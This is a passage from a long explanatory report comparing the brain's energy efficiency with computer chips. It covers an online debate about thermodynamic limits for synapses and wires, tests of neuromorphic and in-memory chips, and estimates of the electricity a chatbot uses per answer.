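Cannell answered that brains and ordinary chips do lose all of it, and that recovering it requires reversible computing, which hardly anyone is developing. DaemonicSigil later worked through the mathematics and reported in the contest's comments that about kT of energy is enough to erase a bit very reliably. Cannell still disagreed. He argued that a machine that lowers the barrier before erasing must also control the barrier reliably, and that the control signal is itself a bit, which uses about 40 kT more unless the machine keeps track of it.

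The trapped-bead experiments support DaemonicSigil on the principle, because lowering the barrier first brought the heat released close to the Landauer bound. But the erasure had to be slow, and the heat figure excludes the energy used to run the laser. Cannell's number looks reasonable for ordinary transistors, because Ho and colleagues assume an energy of 10 to 350 times the Landauer bound for each switch.

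### The work of a synapse

A spike has a larger effect at a strong synapse than at a weak one, and Cannell treats this as an analogue multiplication. An analogue device represents a number as an amount, such as how many ions cross a membrane, rather than as the pattern of 0s and 1s used in a digital circuit. The ion count varies randomly by about its square root, so distinguishing 256 levels, the equivalent of 8 bits, takes about 256² = 65,536 ions.

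*Brain Efficiency* estimates that a synaptic operation requires about 100,000 charge carriers, which Cannell says matches estimates of the number of ions that cross the receiving membrane in a typical transmission. DaemonicSigil interprets this as an energy of about 6,000 eV, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules, per operation. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second, this gives Cannell's figure of 0.1 to 1 watts.

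The result is very sensitive to precision, because each extra bit quadruples the number of carriers. Cannell cites measurements of about 5 bits for the average synapse in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Five bits would need only about 1,000 carriers. He argues that the most precise synapses would still use most of the energy, so average energy use would fall much less than the typical value.

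DaemonicSigil objected that nothing in physics requires the multiplication to be analogue. A digital computer that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and throws the inputs away has to erase at most 16 bits:

2 × 8 × 0.02 eV = 0.32 eV

The 0.32 eV figure is nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's analogue figure of 6,000 eV. Cannell called the comparison nonsense because it ignores the need for reliable bits, the design of a real multiplier and the wires inside it. The 0.32 eV is a fair thermodynamic minimum, but only a reversible computer could approach it. Even at 1 eV for each of the 512 bits in Hänninen's formula, an efficient 8-bit multiplier would need less than a tenth of Cannell's 6,000 eV, not counting the wires.

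In the contest's comments, Cannell gave a much higher count that covered everything a synapse does: storing its weight, applying it, passing on the result and adjusting the weight as the brain learns. He thought a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors to do all this. He assumed 1 eV per transistor and multiplied the total by ten to account for the wires.

If Olin-Ammentorp's range is right, the brain uses between 180,000 and 1.8 million eV per synaptic operation. The table shows that range divided by each proposed minimum.

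| Minimum for one synaptic operation | eV | Brain's energy use, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing only the two 8-bit inputs, at the Landauer bound | 0.32 | 560,000 to 5.6 million |
| Efficient digital multiplier, at the Landauer bound | 9.5 | 19,000 to 190,000 |
| Efficient digital multiplier, at 1 eV per bit | 512 | 350 to 3,500 |
| Cannell's 8-bit analogue multiplication | 6,000 | 30 to 300 |
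| Cannell's digital equivalent of a whole synapse, with wires | 100,000 to 1 million | 0.2 to 18 |

So the brain can be six orders of magnitude from the limit or right at it, depending on the task and the kind of computer. These multiples are calculated as if the synapses used all 20 watts, so they somewhat overstate the energy wasted at the synapse.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that he could not see how synapses could be within even three orders of magnitude of the limit. A spike at one synapse releases about 10,000 molecules of transmitter and sends thousands of ions through the membrane, and the cells then have to pump them all back. Cannell replied that an analogue signal needs many particles to stand out from the noise. That explains why a synapse uses more than one molecule, but it does not show that evolution found the most energy-efficient way to get the precision. Cannell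 said he was not certain that synapses are almost as efficient as physically possible. He claimed only that the brain makes a reasonable trade-off between energy, size and speed.

Another participant doubted that efficient synapses would make an efficient brain. Even if a logic gate from the 1980s used no more energy than its design required, engineers could still replace it with a far better design. Thinking might also need fewer synaptic operations than the brain performs. Cannell regards that as a question about the brain's software, which his hardware estimate does not address.

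### The energy lost in a wire

Brains and chips both consist mostly of wiring, so the energy lost per millimetre of wire matters a great deal. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles about one nanometre long, roughly the quantum wavelength of an electron with an energy of 1 eV. Each tile copies the bit from the tile before it and erases its own old bit. At 1 eV per tile:

1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules × 1,000,000 tiles per millimetre = 160 femtojoules per bit per millimetre

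*Brain Efficiency* rounds this to 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), and gives 10 femtojoules for a less reliable signal at 0.1 eV. Cannell considers this range an excellent fit to the wires on real chips. His figures for the brain imply about a million kilometres of axons and dendrites carrying 10 bits per second, which would need roughly one watt. Levy and Calvert's figure of 3.5 watts for long-distance communication in the cortex is within an order of magnitude of that.

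But thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. DaemonicSigil's example is a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell had already accepted that light and superconductors can carry signals with little or no loss, but he dismissed them as impractical inside a chip because optical parts are far too big and superconductors need cooling. DaemonicSigil answered that some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and that Cannell was now arguing from engineering practicality rather than thermodynamics.

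The physicist Steven Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, went further and rejected the tile model even for ordinary copper. He considered a wire 100 micrometres long whose voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. A signal could cross that wire more than a hundred times during the rise, so the voltage rises along the whole wire together. The wire holds one bit, with no separate copies along its length to erase.

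In the standard account, a chip loses energy because it has to charge and discharge the wire:

energy per bit ≈ ½ × capacitance × voltage²

With Byrnes's rough capacitance and a typical 0.5 volts, the textbook formula gives 11 femtojoules per millimetre, also within Cannell's range. The pseudonymous nanoelectronics physicist spxtr supplied a measured capacitance for Intel's wires, which raises the figure to 19. The textbook formula fits real chips as well as the tile model does, so that fit is weak evidence for the tile model.

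The two models diverge at lower voltages. Byrnes imagined a very thin coaxial cable, a wire inside a grounded tube, that signals with plus or minus 10 millivolts. By the textbook formula, it loses 0.0012 femtojoules per millimetre, about 60,000 times less than Cannell's model predicts for a reliable nanowire. That is about 7.5 eV for the whole millimetre, still more than enough to send one bit reliably, whereas Cannell's model predicts about 1 eV for each of the million nanometres.

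Cannell replied that noise would build up at every step and destroy the signal unless each tile erased it. Byrnes answered that he knew the derivations of the usual formulas for electrical noise, and that they include no such effect. A commenter on Byrnes's post then checked the papers by Cavin and Zhirnov from which Cannell took the tiles. Those papers use tiles to describe the densest possible chip, where each switch must copy its output to about four others. For longer wires, they use the same capacitance formula as Byrnes. This is strong evidence that Cannell applied the tile model to wires it does not describe.

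spxtr also worked out an example with a real coaxial cable, 100 metres long. If one watt goes in at 5 gigahertz, the manufacturer's figures imply that about 0.9 watts turn to heat along the way. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the most information that the remaining signal can carry:

capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power) ≈ 160 billion bits per second

0.906 watts ÷ (1.6 × 10¹¹ bits per second × 100,000 millimetres) ≈ 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre

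That is more than 150 times lower than the bottom of Cannell's range. Ege Erdil, who had thought both sides overconfident, found the calculation fairly convincing. But the calculation uses a theoretical capacity, and real equipment would not get close to 32 bits per second per hertz of bandwidth. Cannell countered that commercial cables use 1 to 5 femtojoules, but spxtr pointed out that the published figures include the electronics at both ends and give only an upper limit on the power.

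In my reading of the physics in these exchanges, Cannell is wrong about wires only if he meant to state a general law. He later said he regretted the word "fundamental" and had meant a trade-off among energy, size and speed. A coaxial cable is also far too thick to connect transistors, so we can't use one to judge how efficient the wires on a chip could become.

### Switches that work at lower voltages

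The best case for large savings on chips comes from Byrnes, who credits it to Eli Yablonovitch, an electrical engineer at Berkeley. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, and some electrons always have enough heat energy to get over it. Cutting this leakage tenfold takes at least 60 millivolts at room temperature, so a good switch needs around 500. A wire could carry a signal well above the noise at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use the same high voltage for both, and the loss rises with the square of the voltage:

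(500 ÷ 0.7)² ≈ 510,000

Engineers could in principle cut the energy lost in a chip's wires by nearly six orders of magnitude. This would not reduce the energy used by the switches, which would soon account for most of the total.

Byrnes describes two ways to get there. One is to put a tiny voltage converter in front of each transistor, perhaps from two blocks of piezoelectric material, which changes shape under a voltage and produces a voltage when squeezed. An IBM group worked on this and seems to have given up. The other is to replace the transistor with a switch that needs less voltage:

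- A nanoscale mechanical switch opens and closes by physical contact. Its moving arm can hold the charge of hundreds of electrons, so a small voltage is enough to move it, but such parts tend to stick and wear out.
- A tunnel transistor lets electrons pass through the barrier by a quantum effect instead of over it. Byrnes thinks this probably works in theory.
- A magnetic switch uses a current to flip a magnet, which changes the resistance of a connection. The known versions do not differ enough between on and off.

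Byrnes thinks several of these rest on sound physics, but he is "not particularly holding [his] breath" for commercial chips. The US National Science Foundation gave Yablonovitch's research centre $50 million over ten years to pursue the general idea, which suggests other physicists took it seriously.

Shorter wires would also save energy. Cannell estimates that the brain could be about ten times smaller in each dimension, which would cut its wiring energy tenfold. The synapses would still use the same power, so each square centimetre of the brain's surface would have to shed up to 100 times as much of their heat. Critics replied that engineers can pump in a colder coolant than blood, which means that some of the brain's limits come from being part of an animal's body.

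### How the contest ended

In July 2023 Gietelink Oldenziel awarded 150 dollars each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Erdil. He had said from the start that he would reward arguments that moved the debate forward and would not rule on who was right. He had been very sympathetic to Cannell and had given a talk on the essay, but by then he was much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably invalid.

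The exchange did settle what Cannell was claiming. A commenter complained that "near thermodynamic limits" suggests a limit on all possible computers, and Cannell agreed that it was fair to ask him to specify "conventional computation", meaning irreversible machines of the kind people now know how to build. His essay already included that restriction, but his shorter statements of the claim often left it out. Cannell accepts that reversible computers could eventually do better, so there is little left to dispute about them.

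The efficiency limit of conventional chips is still uncertain. The forecast by Ho and colleagues is a check that does not use Cannell's tiles. Adjusted to 8-bit arithmetic, their central estimate of the limit is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per multiply-add, 17 to 170 times less than the brain uses for a synaptic operation. This difference is closer to Cannell's one order of magnitude than to Yudkowsky's six. The estimate covers only the arithmetic and the wires between transistors, so a chip that also had to fetch its weights from distant memory would have a smaller advantage.

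### Measurements that would decide it

Cannell said he would change his mind about wires if a conventional room-temperature wire were measured using less than 2 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. To test this, Byrnes proposed sending 40 billion bits per second through 30 metres of Ethernet cable coiled in an insulated box. The coil would give off 2.4 watts at Cannell's threshold, but Byrnes predicted less than 0.05 watts. No one in the discussion reported such a measurement.

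Ordinary circuit boards probably pass this test already. According to Signal Integrity Journal's *How Interconnects Work*, a 1-volt signal delivers 10 milliwatts to a typical 100-ohm line. At 112 billion bits per second, the rate in the magazine's example, each bit carries 89 femtojoules. Even if the line turned all of that energy into heat, the loss would be under 2 femtojoules per bit per millimetre on any line longer than 45 millimetres.

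A test on a chip would be more informative, because Cannell's trade-off between energy and size applies there. Engineers would need to run nanometre-scale wires at a few millivolts and gigahertz speeds with low error rates, and count the energy used by the converters or new switches as well as by the wires.

The clearest evidence that the brain as a whole is not close to the best possible efficiency would be a conventional chip that multiplies by a stored, adjustable 8-bit weight using less than 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, including the energy to read the weight. That limit is a tenth of the lowest estimate for a synaptic operation. The Blackwell Ultra uses nearly 200 times that limit at its 8-bit peak. Finding out how much precision synapses need could also change the answer, since a drop from 8 bits to 5 would lower Cannell's analogue minimum by a factor of 64.

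## How the brain saves energy and what chips can copy

The brain performs its 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule with parts much slower and noisier than transistors. Four features save energy. Each synapse stores its own weight, signals are slow and weak, most neurons are silent at any moment, and the signals inside a cell carry only a few bits of precision. Engineers have built chips that copy each of these features. In the most direct comparison on a language model, one such chip used between a third and just over half of the energy used by the hardware it was compared with, far short of the thousandfold savings that some papers claim.

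### Memory in the same place as computation

A synapse stores its weight as a physical property, largely its size, and applies it in place when a spike arrives. A chip has to fetch most of its weights from separate memory. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) estimates that moving a language model's data takes roughly 100 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

A rough calculation shows what the brain avoids. Suppose it had to fetch the 4.7 bits in a synapse's strength from a chip's high-bandwidth memory, at 4 picojoules per bit, each time a spike arrived:

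10¹⁴ synapses × 0.7 spikes per second × 4.7 bits × 4 picojoules ≈ 1,300 watts

That is 66 times the brain's actual power, and with 10¹⁵ synapses it would be 660 times.

From the same 4.7 bits, Olin-Ammentorp estimates how much the brain can store:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 4.7 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 59 to 590 terabytes

The largest of the 170 accelerators in Olin-Ammentorp's survey hold 288 gigabytes, so it would take between 205 and 2,050 of them to match the estimated storage capacity of the brain's synapses. A language model with a trillion 8-bit weights occupies one terabyte. Nobody knows how much of its synaptic capacity the brain uses, though, and the estimate leaves out other properties that vary between synapses, such as the probability of releasing transmitter.

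The brain can work efficiently while serving only one person because its weights stay in place. In the earlier example of a Blackwell Ultra serving one user, reading the weights took nearly all of the 17.6 joules per token. If the weights never had to move, a token would take about 0.06 joules, no matter how few people were using the chip.

The drawback of the brain's design is that it needs a lot of hardware. A chip reuses the same arithmetic units for billions of weights, but a brain has a separate synapse for every weight, and most synapses are idle at any given moment. This design saves energy only if the idle parts use very little.

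### Slow signals, silent neurons and low precision

Neurons can fire at most about a thousand times a second, while a chip's clock ticks more than a billion times. A neuron's spike changes the voltage across its membrane by about 100 millivolts, whereas chips run at about 700. Since energy rises with the square of the voltage, the brain's lower voltage cuts energy use by a factor of about 50 for the same capacitance. Copying this on a chip would take the low-voltage switches or converters that Byrnes describes. Running a chip slowly also has an economic cost because, as Olin-Ammentorp points out, a processor is an expensive investment that has to pay for itself through high throughput, while a neuron only has to be fast enough for the body to react in time.

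Low activity saves more energy. A typical neuron has about 6,000 synapses and receives about 4,200 spikes a second, but fires only once every 1.4 seconds. A network that updated every synapse each millisecond would perform about 1,400 times as many operations. Chiel and colleagues add that the brain's connections are also sparse. Doubling the number of neurons in each layer of a dense artificial network quadruples both the number of weights and the energy use. In a brain, each neuron connects to a limited number of others, so energy use rises only in proportion to the number of neurons.

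Signals inside a neuron are analogue. Ions that enter through different synapses all shift the same membrane voltage, so the cell adds up its inputs without a separate circuit for addition. Low precision reduces the number of ions needed. Cannell estimates that a signal with 5 bits of precision needs 1/64 as many ions as one with 8 bits. Over longer distances, the neuron switches to spikes, which survive noise better because they are either present or absent.

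Chip designers have already copied the low precision, though in digital form. The 4-bit weights that language models can now use are close to the estimated precision of a synapse. The savings from the four features overlap, so multiplying them would overstate the total. If neurons rarely fire, for example, there would also be fewer weights to fetch.

### NorthPole keeps its weights on the chip

IBM's NorthPole is a digital chip with 256 cores, each of which has its own memory. The chip holds 224 megabytes in all, and no weights enter or leave it while a model is running. DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, describe a research system that runs Granite, an IBM language model with eight billion weights, on 84 of these chips. Each chip holds part of one layer and passes only its results to the next. Serving 28 users,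 the six servers drew 10 kilowatts and wrote 10,341 tokens per second:

10,000 watts ÷ 10,341 tokens per second = 0.97 joules per token

DeBole and colleagues did not measure a competing chip on the same task, but the earlier method gives a rough comparison. The model's 4-bit weights take up 4 gigabytes, which a Blackwell Ultra can read in half a millisecond. At its rated speeds, the chip would use about 0.05 joules per token when serving 28 users at once, including the power for its server and networking but not counting the key-value cache. Chips run well below their rated speeds in practice, but even at ten times this energy per token, the Blackwell Ultra would use less than NorthPole.

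This comparison partly reflects differences in manufacturing. NorthPole's 12-nanometre process is several generations old, and the servers around the chips account for more than half of the 10 kilowatts. NorthPole saves the energy of fetching weights, but its layout leaves many chips waiting, and they still draw power. Each chip handles one user's token at a time, so 28 users can keep only about a third of the 84 chips busy while the model writes. More users would keep more chips busy, but their key-value caches must also fit on the chips, and doubling the conversation length halves the limit to 14 users.

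The figure is much lower for a smaller model. Running a model with three billion weights on 16 chips, NorthPole generated 28,356 tokens per second at 672 watts, or 0.024 joules per token. That counts only the cards that carry the chips, and including the 615 watts that the server draws when idle nearly doubles it.

NorthPole's strongest result is its speed per user, with a new token every 2.8 milliseconds from the larger model. Its limitation is memory capacity. A model with 120 billion weights would need 440 cards in two racks, although at 4 bits each the weights would fit in the memory of one Blackwell Ultra. IBM would need about 260,000 NorthPole chips to match the low estimate of what the brain's synapses can store, and at 50 watts each they would draw 13 megawatts.

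### A language model on Loihi 2

Engineers call chips that imitate neurons more closely neuromorphic. Intel's Loihi 2 has 120 cores that keep weights and neuron states in local memory and exchange messages when their neurons have something to send. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a small language model to it. The model has 370 million weights and replaces matrix multiplication with additions and simpler steps. They compared it with similar-sized models on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a low-power chip for robots and other devices, with one user at a time:

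| Chip and model | Joules per token written | Joules per token of prompt read |
|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, 370 million weights | 0.405 | 0.0037 |
| Jetson, Llama-style, 400 million | 0.72 to 1.2 | 0.0068 to 0.012 |
| Jetson, Qwen, 500 million | 0.79 to 1.2 | 0.0044 to 0.018 |
| H100, same model as Loihi 2 | 9.8 to 10.1 | 0.0009 to 0.0061 |

Loihi 2 used the least energy for writing text, but the comparison favours it in several ways. The Jetson's models used 16-bit weights, while Loihi 2 used 8-bit ones. When a chip serves one user, most of the energy goes to reading weights, so 8-bit weights might have brought the Jetson's energy use down to Loihi 2's. The model adapted for Loihi 2 was also less capable, averaging 39.8% on six language tests in simulation, compared with 51.1% for Qwen. The Loihi 2 figures are estimates from a preliminary implementation. Abreu and colleagues tested it on a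 32-chip machine called Alia Point, so the results do not give the energy use of Hala Point, Intel's much larger Loihi 2 system.

The H100 result is even weaker evidence about hardware. The chip generated only 13 tokens per second, about 1/300 of what its memory bandwidth should allow for such a small model with 16-bit weights. It probably used most of its 10 joules per token while waiting for software. When it processed long prompts, handling many tokens at once, the H100 used about a quarter as much energy per token as Loihi 2.

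### Why counts of operations overstate the savings

Much larger claims are common. In the abstract of *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain*, Feng and Du (2026) credit the Loihi family with "1,000× energy efficiency" without naming a task or a comparison chip. *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) repeats a claim of up to 1,000-fold energy savings.

Many estimates for spiking networks come from counting operations and multiplying them by Horowitz's energy figures for old 45-nanometre chips. In an ordinary network, each input takes a multiplication (3.7 picojoules) and an addition (0.9). In a spiking network, an input is either 0 or 1, so the neuron just adds the weight when a spike arrives. Such a network usually runs for several timesteps to express a range of values. With four timesteps and spikes in 10% of the available slots, which is typical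 of published networks, the count gives:

ordinary network: 3.7 + 0.9 = 4.6 picojoules per input

spiking network: 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36 picojoules per input

The spiking network appears to be 13 times as efficient, but this count leaves out the energy needed to read the weight from memory every time a spike arrives. *An Analytical Estimation of Spiking Neural Networks Energy Efficiency* (2022) uses 20 picojoules for one access to a 32-kilobyte on-chip memory. *Sustainable AI* (2025) notes that ordinary networks can also skip inputs that are zero. The next table accounts for both, assuming that 80% of the ordinary network's inputs are zero.

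| What the estimate includes | Ordinary network, picojoules per input | Spiking network | Spiking network's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 4.6 | 0.36 | 13 times |
| Arithmetic and reading weights | 24.6 | 8.4 | 2.9 times |
| The same, but the ordinary network skips zeros | 4.9 | 8.4 | 0.6 times |

On the last line, the spiking network uses more energy than the ordinary one. The calculation still understates the spiking network's energy use, because it omits the energy needed to send spikes between cores and to update each neuron's voltage at every timestep.

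Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) made this comparison more fully in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*. They paired each spiking network with an ordinary one that can express the same number of values. A neuron that can fire up to T times has T + 1 possible spike counts, so its counterpart needs log₂(T + 1) bits, rounded up. Their model includes the energy used for arithmetic, memory and communication, and bases the energy of moving spikes on the original Loihi chip. In this model, a spiking network with five timesteps uses less energy only if its neurons fire, on average, in less than 5.7% of timesteps.

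They then took activity levels from a real image classifier, VGG16, on two sets of pictures with three to eight timesteps. The spiking version used more energy in 11 of the 12 cases, up to 2.27 times as much, and saved about 1% in the other. These energies are calculated, and the model covers only networks that represent values by the number of spikes. Codes based on the timing of spikes might do better. If a timestep stands for one millisecond, the brain's average of 0.7 spikes per second per neuron means that a neuron fires in 0.07% of timesteps, far less often than in published spiking networks.

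Some estimates that include data movement still find that spiking networks use less energy. In *Joint A-SNN* (2023), a spiking network used slightly more energy than its non-spiking counterpart to move data but 12.5 times less for computation, and its total was lower.

Energy measured on a device can differ greatly from an estimate based on counting operations. Delimpasis, Moraiti and colleagues (2026), in *NAVIR*, built a system that recognises speech from sound and lip movements on Akida, a neuromorphic chip sold by BrainChip. Counting operations with Horowitz's figures gave it an estimated 13-fold energy advantage over its non-spiking counterpart. On real hardware, its lip-reading part used about five times less energy per inference than the processor of a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and over 100 times less than a laptop's graphics chip. Neither is a good comparison, because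 the Raspberry Pi's processor is not designed for neural networks and one small job at a time uses little of a laptop graphics chip's capacity. A fairer test would run both networks on accelerators of the same generation and include idle power, which was 0.9 watts in earlier tests of Akida.

### Analogue computing inside memory

Analogue in-memory chips copy the brain more closely, because the device that stores a weight also does the multiplication. Engineers arrange these devices in a grid and apply the inputs as voltages along its rows. The current through each device equals the voltage times the device's conductance, which represents the weight. The currents in each column add up, so the grid multiplies a list of inputs by a matrix of weights in one step.

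*Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) calculates that a grid could run a model with seven billion weights on about 0.0003 joules per token, about 1/3,000 of NorthPole's measured figure for a slightly larger model. That is 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per weight, close to the lowest estimate for a synaptic operation. The figure is a design calculation that excludes the circuits that turn the currents back into digital numbers, and those circuits can use up much of the saving. A neuron avoids most of this energy use because it only has to detect whether its voltage has crossed a threshold, which amounts to a one-bit conversion.

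IBM has built an analogue chip for speech recognition and transcription, but speech networks are much smaller than current language models. Language models also produce data that change with every token, whereas a grid works best with fixed weights. *Perspective* (2026) cites a 2025 design by Leroux and colleagues that uses analogue memory to handle attention, the step that uses the key-value cache.

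Denser memory would make large models more practical. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) presents an analogue circuit based on flash, the kind of memory in phones and memory cards, that fits 4.8 million weights in a square millimetre. At that density, the eight-billion-weight model on NorthPole would fit in about 1,700 square millimetres of silicon, one-fortieth of the area of the 84 NorthPole chips. But small test circuits can give a misleading picture of efficiency. The same paper cites a digital in-memory circuit rated at 444 trillion operations per joule, about 40 times the Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit peak. That circuit stores only one megabit, so holding the model at 4 bits per weight would take more than 30,000 of them, plus the wiring to connect them. It can also work with numbers of 1 to 8 bits, so the rating probably applies to the shortest.

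Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, consider processing in or near memory to be the most promising short-term way to reduce the overhead of moving data. They expect it to work alongside ordinary accelerators. They think neuromorphic chips are not ready for production use with the largest models.

### Two views on what to copy

In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) look for energy-saving principles in the brain's architecture, signals and ways of learning. They call their approach "biologically informed engineering" and do not want engineers to imitate biology for its own sake. They suggest that the brain's energy use stays so steady because background activity at rest does useful work, which reduces the extra energy needed when a task arrives. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the report of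 a US National Science Foundation workshop, likewise proposes using neuroscience principles to reduce AI's heavy use of energy and data.

Olin-Ammentorp's list is narrower. Chip companies are already working hard to make multiplication use less energy, so he thinks researchers inspired by the brain should work on combining dense, cheap memory with computation, avoiding conversion between analogue and digital signals, and learning while in use. A person can act on a new experience at once, while developers usually have to retrain a language model to change its weights.

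The two views overlap on learning and differ mainly on how much chips could gain from copying the brain's signals. The evidence so far favours Olin-Ammentorp, since spiking networks lose most of their apparent advantage once memory's energy use is counted. The amount of energy that better memory would save depends on where the chip is used. In the Blackwell Ultra example, reading the weights takes over 99% of the energy with one user but only 24% with 1,000, so stationary weights would help a robot or a phone far more than a busy data centre. Better memory would still save a data centre some energy on each user's key-value cache.

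Better memory can also conflict with learning while in use. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) proposes building a trained model permanently into analogue hardware, which might improve energy efficiency by orders of magnitude. The hardware would never have to move the weights, but the model could not learn anything that required changing them.

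## How much energy a language model uses to answer

A chatbot uses roughly 0.3 watt-hours of electricity, or about 1,000 joules, to answer a typical question. A day of programming with an AI agent uses thousands of times as much, even on the same chips, because the model reads and writes far more tokens. Most published figures are estimates, because AI companies rarely disclose how large their models are or how much electricity an answer takes. Outsiders calculate them from the likely size of the model, the length of the text and the efficiency of the hardware.

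### From tokens to watt-hours

Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* (2025) works through the estimate for GPT-4o, which was then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model. OpenAI has not published its size. Epoch assumed that it has 400 billion weights and is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some of them. With a quarter of the weights active and two FLOPs for each active weight, an answer of 500 tokens (about 400 words) takes:

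500 × 2 × 100 billion = 10¹⁴ FLOPs

An H100 could do this in 0.1 seconds at its 16-bit peak. Epoch assumed that chips serving chatbots reach only 10% of their peak, so the answer uses a full second of one chip's time. Because of batching, the user waits longer than that. Including its share of the server and the building, an H100 can draw 1,500 watts, and tests by Microsoft researchers suggest that chips running language models average about 70% of their maximum power:

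1 second × 1,500 watts × 0.7 = 1,050 joules = 0.29 watt-hours

That is 2.1 joules per token written.

The 10% utilisation is a rough guess, which Epoch supported with market prices. Companies that host Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download, charged about $3.50 per million output tokens. That would rent an H100 for 1.75 hours at $2 an hour, and generating a million tokens in that time would take 13% of the chip's peak 16-bit computing speed. The hosts presumably keep some of the $3.50 as profit, which would mean they use less chip time and have higher utilisation.

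Epoch chose values that raise its estimate, and thinks other assumptions could give anything from 0.1 to 4 watt-hours. A busy data centre of newer Blackwell Ultra chips, at 0.59 trillion FLOPs per joule in 8-bit arithmetic, would use only 170 joules (0.05 watt-hours) for the same answer. The older but still widely quoted figure of 3 watt-hours comes from de Vries (2023), who assumed older chips, a larger model and exchanges with 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output.

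Long prompts take much more energy to answer. Epoch estimates that a GPT-4o answer uses 2.5 watt-hours when the prompt is 10,000 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article, and 40 watt-hours when it is 100,000 tokens. Reading 10,000 tokens takes 20 times as much arithmetic as writing 500 but only about seven times as much energy, presumably because the chip can process the prompt's tokens together. With very long prompts, energy use grows faster than the length because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. At the time of the estimate, Google offered models that accept over a million tokens, which Epoch takes as a sign that developers can avoid much of this growth. The 40 watt-hour estimate may therefore be too high for newer models.

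### What Google measured

The most detailed figure from inside a large AI company comes from Google. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text prompt to the Gemini app took 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. They took power readings from the machines that serve Gemini, including those running the smaller models that sort and rank prompts, over a day or longer:

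energy per prompt = (power × hours allocated × PUE, summed over all machines) ÷ number of prompts

| Component | Watt-hours per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 | 58% |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines kept ready for surges and failures | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 | 8% |

The accelerators' share is higher than the 40% that Epoch estimates for AI data centres at peak operation. One reason is that Google's data centres have an average PUE of 1.09, while Epoch assumed 1.4.

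The result depends heavily on what the analyst counts. Elsworth and colleagues got 0.10 watt-hours when they counted only the accelerators' energy, and only in the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. They consider this closer to a typical benchmark, which tests a well-used chip on its own. The 0.24 watt-hour figure leaves out training, the user's phone or laptop, and the networks that carry the prompt.

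Google also calculated its median in an unusual way. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt, which was 0.24 watt-hours. They preferred a median because a small number of prompts, with many tokens or on underused machines, take a disproportionate amount of energy, but those prompts still count toward the total. If 90% of prompts took 0.24 watt-hours and 10% took 10, the median would be 0.24 and the mean 1.2. Google did not publish the mean, so outsiders can't calculate Gemini's total energy use from the number of prompts.

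Elsworth and colleagues also report that the median energy per prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of the machines. The model improvements include mixtures of experts, shorter number formats and small models trained to imitate larger ones. A 33-fold fall implies that the median started at about 8 watt-hours, more than 25 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, when Google's comparison begins. Some of the fall may therefore have occurred because Google's system was inefficient at the start. Some may also come from using the median, which can drop suddenly when the middle prompt moves to a smaller model.

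No one has independently verified Google's data, according to TechRadar's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*. Two of the researchers whose higher estimates Google cited, Shaolei Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao, objected that Google had compared its median with their averages.

### Other figures for a short chat

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours (quoted in Willison, 2025). He gave no method and did not say whether the figure included idle machines, cooling or long queries.

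*Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a study published by Microsoft, models large-scale services and estimates a median of 0.31 watt-hours, with half of the results between 0.16 and 0.60. These figures are close, but only Google's is a measurement, and the others cover different models and use different kinds of average.

*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from Epoch AI, gives a higher figure of about 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. This figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, which the 2025 estimates leave out, so it is not evidence that answers now use more energy.

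Researchers can measure downloadable models directly, but the result depends on how they run the test. AI Energy Score gives an H100 one prompt at a time, while the ML.ENERGY benchmark imitates a commercial service that batches requests. Elsworth and colleagues found that the two projects' results for a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 differed sixfold, at about 1.7 and 0.28 watt-hours per prompt.

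The lower figure, 1,000 joules per prompt, is almost certainly ML.ENERGY's, given the batching. If the answers averaged 270 to 500 tokens, the model used 2 to 4 joules per token, similar to Epoch's figure of 2.1 for GPT-4o.

### Why a chat prompt no longer represents AI use

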